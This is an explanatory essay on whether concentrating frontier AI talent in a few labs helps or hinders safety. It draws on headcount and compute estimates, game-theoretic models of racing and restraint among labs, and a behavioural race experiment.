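# Whether concentrating AI talent in a few labs helps or hinders safety

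## What talent concentration means and how it could affect safety

Talent concentration is the degree to which the people who can build or assess the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models work for a few organisations. Most of these people now work for a handful of companies known as frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether this makes a serious accident or misuse more or less likely. One camp holds that a few well-staffed labs can take care, guard their models closely and agree with one another on limits. Their opponents reply that when a few labs employ nearly everyone who understands the technology, those labs escape informed criticism, share the same blind spots and make decisions that affect everyone else.

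Both camps could be right, because "concentration" can refer either to how many labs the experts are divided among or to how many experts work outside the labs.

### The labs and the people who build frontier models

At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also lists Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) as top frontier developers. Chinese companies are some months behind and often release open-weight models, which anyone may download. On a measure of hacking ability reported in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model, from the Chinese firm Z.ai, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier.

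These companies have thousands of employees, few of whom could design a frontier model. OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, but the new jobs were in sales and product development as well as research. Headcounts are also hard to compare across labs. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of staff, revenue and funding, cautions that a count for OpenAI includes support staff, while the figure for Google's AI division may leave out people who do the same work.

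Only guesses exist for the size of the much smaller group that can extend the frontier. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, from around the start of 2025, a venture capitalist repeats one technologist's guess that "maybe 100 people" in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number has since grown. Eight sources gave Reuters figures from a few dozen to around a thousand, in a story The Daily Herald carried as *OpenAI, Google, xAI in fierce battle for superstar AI talent*. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026) gives a newer figure of "perhaps only a few hundred people". 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* quotes a headhunter who counts 200 people in China alone who could lead a large pretraining run, the long and expensive first stage of training. These guesses do not all describe the same group, since leading a training run is a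 rarer skill than contributing to one, and "hundreds" is about as precise an estimate as they support.

Talent is scarce partly because the work often calls for doctoral-level training, which takes years, and demand has grown faster than universities can train people. A reason more specific to the field is that much of the practical knowledge is never published. Researchers in 华尔街见闻's account call this knowledge a "recipe", which covers how large to make the model, in what proportions to mix the data, which training route to take, and tricks that people learn by watching runs fail. Practice is also hard to get, because a single full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more in computing. Only companies with thousands of specialised chips can offer that experience, so universities can seldom provide it, though they can teach the mathematics.

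Technical staff take their know-how with them when they change labs. ByteDance's model team lost nearly 70 core technical staff in a year, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as closer to one tightly connected ecosystem than to a set of isolated rivals. Counting labs therefore overstates how separate their knowledge is.

The best long-run data cover a much wider workforce. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to reconstruct moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and classed jobs as AI-related by searching their titles and descriptions for keywords. The 10% of firms that took in the most AI workers received 55.8% of all AI workers' moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Firms that had already hired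 more AI workers also attracted more new ones. In the study's model, an exponent of 1 would mean that a firm with twice the accumulated AI hires draws twice as many new ones. The estimate for the United States was 1.046, so such a firm draws about 2.06 times as many, an advantage that is slight in any one year but compounds.

But hiring outside AI was even more concentrated, with the top tenth of firms taking about 83% throughout. In the United States, an average of 27% of the firms at the centre of the AI network also dropped out of that group each year, compared with under 10% in the non-AI network. The data stop in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the ten most central American firms included Walmart and General Motors. The study is good evidence that AI workers gather where others have gone before them, but it cannot show how a few hundred frontier researchers are spread over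 five labs.

### The experts outside

Outside experts are people who can assess frontier models but don't work for a frontier lab, such as academics, government staff and the staff of nonprofit evaluators. Assessing a model takes different skills from building one, so these experts need not be able to run a large training project, but there are still few of them. METR, a nonprofit that tests the labs' newest models for dangerous abilities, had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Its founder, Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, said that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but was short of people. METR was offering up to $503,000 a year, while top OpenAI researchers regularly receive more than $10 million, according to The Daily Herald.

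*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) describes the same shortage more broadly: few organisations outside a handful of frontier labs and academic groups can do difficult evaluation work quickly, or do difficult work on alignment, which means making models pursue the aims their developers intend. MATS, which trains newcomers to the field, has supported only several hundred people since 2021. The labs also recruit from universities, and a census study of 42,000 AI researchers has examined this movement.

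### Talent, computing power and market share

Arguments about "concentration in AI" often mix up who employs the experts, who has the computing power (or "compute"), and who has the customers. These overlap, but one can be concentrated without the others.

Epoch AI's estimates of compute use at the end of 2025 take as their unit one H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip:

| Lab | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
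|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the worldwide total in service at the time at about 16 million, or 12 million if new chips took six months to enter service instead of three. The five labs' share was therefore between 38% and about half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, social media recommendation systems, and much else. Frontier skill is probably more concentrated than compute.

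Compute can also change hands without any researcher changing employer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Judging the spread of expertise by share of revenue would miss most of the Chinese researchers. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's overview, yet Chinese models trail the frontier by months.

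Still, the three tend to rise together. A lab with a strong model earns and raises more money, which it spends on compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and by the third quarter the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. Researchers go where they can run large experiments, which is why Meta promised recruits "industry-leading levels of compute" on top of their pay. Large compute budgets also make talent more valuable, because the more a failed training run costs, the more a company will pay for someone who knows how to avoid one. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) links the dominance of a few companies in chips and cloud services with a drift of top researchers from universities to those companies. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*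 (2026) calls the pattern a self-reinforcing cycle that also keeps talent in a few rich countries.

The cycle could grow stronger. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, two companies hold 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster each year than the world total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. But staff can leave the leading labs before funding shifts elsewhere. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and others left to start Safe Superintelligence.

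### A worked example with 1,000 experts

Suppose that 1,000 people in the world can build or assess frontier models, and compare three ways of employing them.

| Case | Labs | Experts in each lab | Experts outside | Share in the three largest labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 300 | 100 | 90% |
| B | 6 | 150 | 100 | 45% |
| C | 3 | 200 | 400 | 60% |

Going from A to B doubles the number of rival labs from three to six. This changes competition between the labs and the prospects for an agreement among them, but the pool of outsiders who could check their work stays at 100. Going from A to C keeps the number of labs at three and increases that pool from 100 to 400. A government could move towards B by breaking up the large labs, or towards C by hiring several hundred lab researchers into public institutes.

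The last column shows why a single measure is misleading. B is the least concentrated by share of experts in the three largest labs, followed by C and then A. Yet B does not improve outside scrutiny and may weaken it slightly, because the same 100 outsiders now have six labs to watch. Someone who fears a race also has good reason to object to B, but none to object to C.

The dispute is about both how many labs there should be and how many of the people who understand frontier models should work outside them. These questions are independent, so a person could consistently want few labs and many outside experts, or many of both (for example, six labs with 100 such people each and 400 more outside).

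This simplified example treats experts as interchangeable and assumes that those outside the labs keep their skills and can examine the models, neither of which is guaranteed. It also does not account for a drawback of C, where each lab has lost a third of its experts, some of whom may have worked on safety.

### Four outcomes and the channels that lead to them

"Safety" also needs dividing, and four outcomes matter here. The first is the care that a lab takes before it trains or releases a model, including its willingness to delay. The second is the protection of models from theft, especially theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The third is the detection of errors in a model's behaviour or in the methods used to test it. The fourth is accountability, meaning whether anyone outside the lab can demand reasons for its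 decisions and impose consequences. An arrangement can improve one of these outcomes and damage another. For example, giving more outsiders direct access to a model's weights should help them find errors, but it also gives a thief more people to target.

How carefully labs develop AI depends mainly on how many labs there are. More rivals could raise racing pressure, the incentive to put speed ahead of safety because a rival may arrive first. Fewer labs might find it easier to agree on pacing, or deliberately slowing capability work so that safety work and institutions can catch up. If researchers spread into new companies, frontier work could also move from labs with established safety practices to labs without them.

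Protection from theft depends on how many sites hold valuable models, how well each lab guards its own, and how likely people with legitimate access are to steal or leak weights or methods.

Both quantities matter for detecting errors. Researchers who share training, employers and assumptions may make correlated errors, meaning the same mistake in several places at once. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, raises the concern that losing academics to industry could leave society without the expertise to govern what the labs build. Independent evaluators, organisations outside a lab that test its models or check its safety claims, could make up for some of that loss if they have enough skilled staff and enough access.

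Konwinski (2026) warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that accountability may weaken when a single lab's choice settles the outcome for everyone, and that such a lab can start to see itself as the technology's governor. A last channel is employee leverage, the power that researchers have over a lab because they are scarce and hard to replace. OpenAI's employees used this leverage in 2023 to bring back a chief executive whom the board had fired, and Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers are leading a revolt inside their own companies.

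## How the number of rival labs changes the pressure to cut safety

The number of labs matters mainly because of racing pressure. The more rivals a lab has, the more likely it is that one of them will overtake it while it spends an extra month testing a model. Several economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this race. In these models, each lab makes the choice that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. The labs reach a Nash equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing only its own choice. The modeller can then calculate the catastrophe probability, the chance that AI development ends in a disaster that harms everyone, whichever lab caused it.

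In most of these models, adding labs raises the probability of catastrophe. How much it rises depends heavily on what a lab gains by coming first.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work builds on. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

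A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range of capabilities, μ, matters because giving up all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score. When μ is 1, the weakest team can match the strongest and most careful team by dropping its precautions, but when μ is 10, dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

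Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the task was. All teams then face the same decision and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and letting an equally careful rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win brings a gain of *se*. The total gain is ε*se*/μ.
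- In the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = μ/(*en*). The probability of catastrophe is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*) when μ is less than *en*, and zero otherwise.

Adding teams lowers the expected harm to each team from cutting safety slightly, but doesn't change the gain. A team with many rivals rarely wins, so it rarely suffers the consequences of its own recklessness. With *e* and μ both equal to 1, the probability of catastrophe is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity, *e*, would lower the probability to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

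Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these catastrophe probabilities:

| What each team knows | *e* = 1, μ = 1: two teams | *e* = 1, μ = 1: five teams | *e* = 0.5, μ = 4: two teams | *e* = 0.5, μ = 4: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
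| Every team's | 67% | 83% | 12.0% | 26.5% |

The fall from 4.7% to 4.0% is an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. Teams generally take less care when they have more rivals. A team with a capability of 1, for example, would choose a safety level of 0.67 against one rival and only 0.33 against four. But in this version the most capable team always wins, and more capable teams cut fewer corners. The best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two, and here that outweighs the general loss of care. The exception disappears as more teams join. With the same enmity and range of capabilities, the risk is lowest, at about 3%, with three or four teams, and rises to 6.4% with six and 34% with ten.

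When every team knows every capability, the leader sets its safety level to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the runner-up has just enough reason not to risk catching up. A team far behind the leader therefore adds no pressure. Extra teams raise the danger only because they make a close runner-up more likely.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities is dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) showed that part of this conclusion depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. In its model of two rival states, a higher score improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much the odds improve. A state that leads by half a point wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and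 99% when it is 10.

Learning a rival's capability can lead labs to relax if they find they are far apart, or to cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is likely to decide the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model of two firms, hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain, which also counts against secrecy. These findings matter for outside scrutiny because labs can learn from published test results how far ahead their rivals are. If small leads do not settle the race, that is a weaker objection to publishing the results than the 2013 model suggests.

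### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the 2013 model, a new team brings its own capability and takes nothing from the others, but real labs compete for the same researchers and chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that these resources are scarce. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down.

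With the same technology and total resources, splitting those resources among more firms leads each firm to put a larger share of what it has into speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster and spends less on safety, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster once someone builds it.

In the model, a firm can also expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, yet firms still race. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, that every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and that any attempt has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. The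 expected value of reaching AGI is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, while a firm that stands aside as a rival gets there can expect −20.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also lower the risk of disaster when the number of firms is below the critical number, because the firms have room to spend on safety as well as speed, but it raises the risk when the number is above it. This complicates the common proposal to limit computing power. Dziuda suggests that limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain may work better, though consolidation has drawbacks that this model leaves out.

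### How much a head start is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race between labs by modeling a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future earnings of all of them.

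Gan asks what it would take for a lab to accept one more month of delay. The answer is a hurdle, the amount by which a month's delay must reduce the danger. Three steps give the formula:

1. A lab that arrives a month sooner gains *r*, the monthly discount rate, because it collects its earnings earlier.
2. It also gains κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from better odds of winning the market. *N* is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds.
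3. Against these gains, the lab weighs only the danger that its own speed adds. Its models account for 1/*N* of the industry's total danger, so delay must reduce the total by *N* times the lab's private gain before the lab will accept it.

Multiplying the private gain by *N* gives the hurdle, *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. The first term arises because a racing lab counts too little of the danger, and the second because it hopes to take the prize from its rivals. Both terms grow as more labs join. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% a month and the second 7.5%, so the hurdle is about 8.3%.

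A common rule that sets the same research share for every lab removes both distortions. The labs arrive together, one of them wins the prize in any case, and the hurdle falls to *r*, or 0.25%. Gan's results show how far apart these outcomes are:

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
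| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 75% for three labs is an assumption. Gan took it, along with the 18-month takeoff, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose figures are judgments. He also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ so that the model produced this result. The model calculates only the change from that starting point when a lab joins or leaves, or when a rule binds all the labs. If the starting probability is 25% instead, the hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. A common rule still lowers the catastrophe probability, to 3.8%, but the reduction is 21 percentage points rather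 than 69.

Gan's main version also assumes that a fixed amount of danger is divided among the labs, so a fourth lab raises the risk only by making all of them hurry. When he instead fixes the danger that each lab brings, the hurdle peaks at 8.3% with three labs, then falls to about 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, so labs do not necessarily race harder as more of them join. Total risk still rises with each added lab from one to five, because each brings its own dangerous models.

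The results for three labs suggest that their number matters less than the prize for speed. Halving κ, so that a head start counts for half as much, lowers the catastrophe probability from 75% to 49%, while removing one lab lowers it to 53%. Three labs with no prize for speed are far safer than two that race. Gan gets a similar effect from an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then pull ahead, and the hurdle drops to *r* however many labs there are. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing helps foreign competitors.

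Restraint by a single lab reduces the risk less than a common rule would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Rivals also slow down in Gan's three-lab example, but only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

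The danger discussed so far comes from development. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) looks at when firms release a finished product. In the model, two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product at once, which shows everyone whether it is safe, or spend a period testing it in private, which may miss a fault. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. A firm whose product proves unsafe withdraws it and pays for part of the damage.

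In one example, two firms each have a product with a 55% chance of being unsafe, which earns 1 if it is safe and loses 1 if it isn't. A firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market. Releasing now loses 0.10 on average (0.45 − 0.55), and testing would reveal any fault before release, so two firms acting together would wait. Competing firms also consider the head start. If the two products are certain to be safe or unsafe together, the head start is worth 0.135, and each firm releases early whatever the other does. If the products are independent, it is worth only 0.061, and early release pays only for a firm whose rival also releases early, because the two then split the market and the first-period loss evenly. Choi and colleagues call the independent case a race driven by the fear of missing out.

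Similar products make the race worse because a head start is valuable only against a rival whose product also works. AI products have become more similar, as many now derive from a small set of models.

The opposite problem appears when testing is poor and the products are alike, because each firm would then rather let the other release first and learn from the result. Choi and colleagues describe this as too little early release because the firms' combined profits are lower than they could be, but it may be better for public safety. They find that when a failure would do great harm to society, it is best in most cases for neither firm to release early. They assume that a firm can withdraw a faulty product without further harm, which is more realistic for a chatbot that gives bad advice than for a model whose weights thieves have copied.

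Reducing the number of labs to one removes the race, but in the same model a sole developer still takes risks that society would refuse whenever it bears too small a share of the damage. For example, if society's loss from a failure is ten times the firm's, while the total benefit of a safe product is only three times the firm's profit, the firm will release some products that ought to stay in testing.

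### Can competition reward safety?

Competition also gives firms a reason to be safe. In the model of Choi and colleagues, if both firms release products and only one product proves safe, its maker gets the whole market in the next period. A monopolist has no rival's customers to win, and its own customers have nowhere else to go after a failure. The firms in this model choose when to release a product, not how safe to make it, but the same reasoning applies to both choices. A lab that expects to lose business after a serious failure has a reason to prevent one, and ratings of labs' safety practices could strengthen that reason.

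The models that predict the most danger from competition leave out the profit a lab could earn from a reputation for safety. In the 2013 model, safety only lowers a team's score. Gan keeps safety spending fixed and does not count income from customers, so the labs in his model could not profit from being careful even if customers wanted them to be. His figures therefore measure only the harms of rivalry.

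The market probably rewards labs much less for preventing catastrophes than for preventing everyday failures. Customers notice wrong answers, outages and leaked data, and they can switch suppliers. They cannot easily notice that a lab has skipped tests for a danger that has never occurred. A large enough catastrophe would also leave no market in which a careful lab could benefit from its caution. And when labs build their models in similar ways, a failure at one may drive customers away from all of them.

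Labs can also compete to look safe, which is easier than being safe if nobody can check. Whether rivalry rewards real precautions therefore depends partly on how many outside experts can tell the difference. If there were many labs and few such experts, labs would face most of the pressure to race but get little reward for taking real precautions.

### How people behave in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to a race with money at stake. The study recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each player represented a company in a race against one other player and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more per round. After the fifth round, each further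 round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The company that was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but it could lose everything it had earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a 90% risk would make people more careful than a 60% risk, but it did not. Players' general taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players were significantly more reckless in a direct comparison, but far more of them came from South Africa, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality and other traits.

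The rival's last move did predict an unsafe choice. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 2.4 times as high. The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to turn to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two main versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance. Theory also gives a reason to doubt the claim. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

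The experiment supports one claim of the race models, that people match a rival's recklessness even at a high risk to themselves. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and bystanders. Every race also had two players, so the experiment cannot show how adding rivals affects behavior.

If people copy recklessness, it could spread faster in a larger field. If each rival has a 20% chance of cutting corners in a given round, a player with four rivals sees at least one do so 59% of the time. The only test so far, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), had language models play the same game in groups of up to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race,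 so this is weak evidence about how companies would behave.

### From labs to researchers

These models represent a lab as a level of capability or a stock of resources, and none of them includes researchers. The argument about talent concentration therefore needs a further step that links where researchers work to what their labs do.

That step is shortest when researchers leave to found a new lab, but this adds racing pressure only if the new lab gets close to the frontier. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a dozen small companies founded by former lab staff would put no pressure on the leader unless one of them also got enough computing power to catch up. Splitting the leading lab into two equal halves would immediately put both under pressure.

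The effect of staff moving between existing labs is harder to judge. Staff take know-how with them, which makes labs more alike in capability. In the 2013 model that is dangerous, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety. In Gan's model, labs slow down if knowledge spreads so quickly that a lead isn't worth chasing. Racing for a discovery is still worthwhile if it takes a year to reach other labs, but much less so if it takes a week. Nobody has measured this delay well enough to say which model fits better.

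Moving researchers out of the labs altogether, as in the earlier example with 1,000 experts, doesn't change the number of rivals. If every lab loses the same proportion of its staff, none gains on the others. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result about resources raises a possible objection to such a move for people worried about racing. If skilled staff count as a resource and there are fewer firms than the critical number, taking staff from every lab slows the race but could also make it more likely to end in disaster, because the labs have less to spare for safety. With more firms than the critical number, the same transfer would make disaster less likely. No one knows whether today's industry is above or below that number.

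## Whether a small number of labs can agree to slow down

In Gan's model, a rule that binds every lab reduces the risk of catastrophe about four times as much as restraint by one lab alone. The labs could agree to such a rule without waiting for a government to impose it. People who think concentration helps safety expect agreement to be easier when there are few enough labs for their leaders to all meet.

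### What an agreement needs

An agreement to slow down works best with few parties, behaviour that each party can observe, a cost for breaking the terms, and no outsider who can overtake everyone in the meantime. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain most of these conditions with a simple comparison. They treat careful development as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if everyone took care but each is tempted not to. Five things make cooperation more likely:

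- trust that the other company will cooperate
- a large gain if both do
- a small loss for a company that takes care alone
- a small gain for a company that exploits a careful rival
- a bad result for everyone if nobody takes care

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each get 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race. A company that slows down alone gets 0, and one that races alone gets 12. Each company then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If a penalty of 4 for racing alone reduces the 12 to 8, a company does better by slowing down when it is more than two-thirds sure its rival will do the same.

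The number of companies affects trust, although it is not one of the five factors. Suppose a company has four rivals and its restraint is wasted if any of them races. To be two-thirds sure that all four will hold back, it must be about 90% sure of each, assuming that they decide independently. Having fewer companies therefore helps. But Askell and colleagues point out that a company can gain more by cheating when a small advance would put it in front, as it would if the companies were closely matched. A field of three equal labs would benefit from being small, but each lab would be more tempted to cheat.

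Askell and colleagues discuss penalties by comparing two American programmes of industry self-regulation, Responsible Care in chemicals and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Researchers generally rate the nuclear programme as more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor it and impose sanctions. A company's promise about its own conduct has no such backing. In 2018 OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a project qualified.

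### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government's help. In their model, each firm continuously chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits may happen at any time, and the risk may grow with the distance above the threshold.

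In the model, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate, β, as its rival's capability rises. The model compares racing, in which both firms always move at full speed, with pacing, in which a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader generally holds back. Once pacing firms are level at the threshold, both advance at the speed of safety research.

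The result is easiest to follow if the danger above the threshold is a constant, λ:

1. When both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If λ is smaller than this, both firms prefer the race and pacing cannot last.
2. Now take a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. By holding back at the threshold, the leader gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. If λ is larger than this, even such a leader gains by holding back for a while, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium.
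3. Between these two values, each pattern is an equilibrium, and what the firms do depends on what they expect of each other.

If the danger varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant danger that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which gives these three regions:

| Effective hazard (per unit of time) | Possible patterns |
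|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

The example sets the effective hazard at 0.9, in the middle region. For each unit of current profit, two level firms that pace from the threshold can expect a total of 0.400, while two that race can expect 0.345. But a firm with a small lead cannot get the better result by slowing down alone. If its rival never stops racing, a leader that waits for the rival to catch up and then races again gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced throughout. An agreement could do the most good here, because it would only have to change what the firms expect of each other.

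The firms could also enforce the agreement themselves. Each would go slowly as long as the other did, and after any breach both would race forever. In the middle region this threat is credible, since racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But it is dangerous, because the punishment also exposes everyone else to the disaster.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. When the danger is constant, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. But firms already far above the threshold may not pause at all. They would give up too much growth and be exposed to the danger for too long while waiting for safety to catch up, so the leader keeps racing. Labs that put off an agreement may therefore no longer want one later.

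Nobody has measured which region the real industry is in, but a rough calculation suggests that firms interested only in profit would not slow down. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes mass extinction this decade above 10%, according to 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026). Spread over the years to the end of 2029, 10% is about 3% a year. At that risk, such firms would slow down only if racing added less than about 3 percentage points a year to their profit growth. The gain from racing is probably much larger, since Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in one quarter of 2026.

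This is one person's estimate, and it leaves out smaller disasters that could still ruin a company. The people who run labs also have non-financial reasons to avoid extinction. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took account of harm to society. Still, on these figures, profit alone would not make labs hold back.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Labs finish and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival can see it. A firm that secretly breaks a pacing agreement builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but both firms are now moving at full speed, so the cheating firm keeps its lead and the extra profit until disaster strikes.

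A longer lag makes cheating more rewarding. With the values above, the formula implies that pacing survives a lag of up to 0.61 units of time if the danger is a constant 0.9, but only 0.09 if it is 0.6. The lag makes no difference below the lower cutoff, where pacing always fails, or above the upper cutoff, where it always survives. Secrecy therefore matters in the middle region, where an agreement would otherwise be most useful.

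This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information because firms here can keep adjusting their speed. If each firm can see its rival's progress, it can slow down on the condition that the rival does too.

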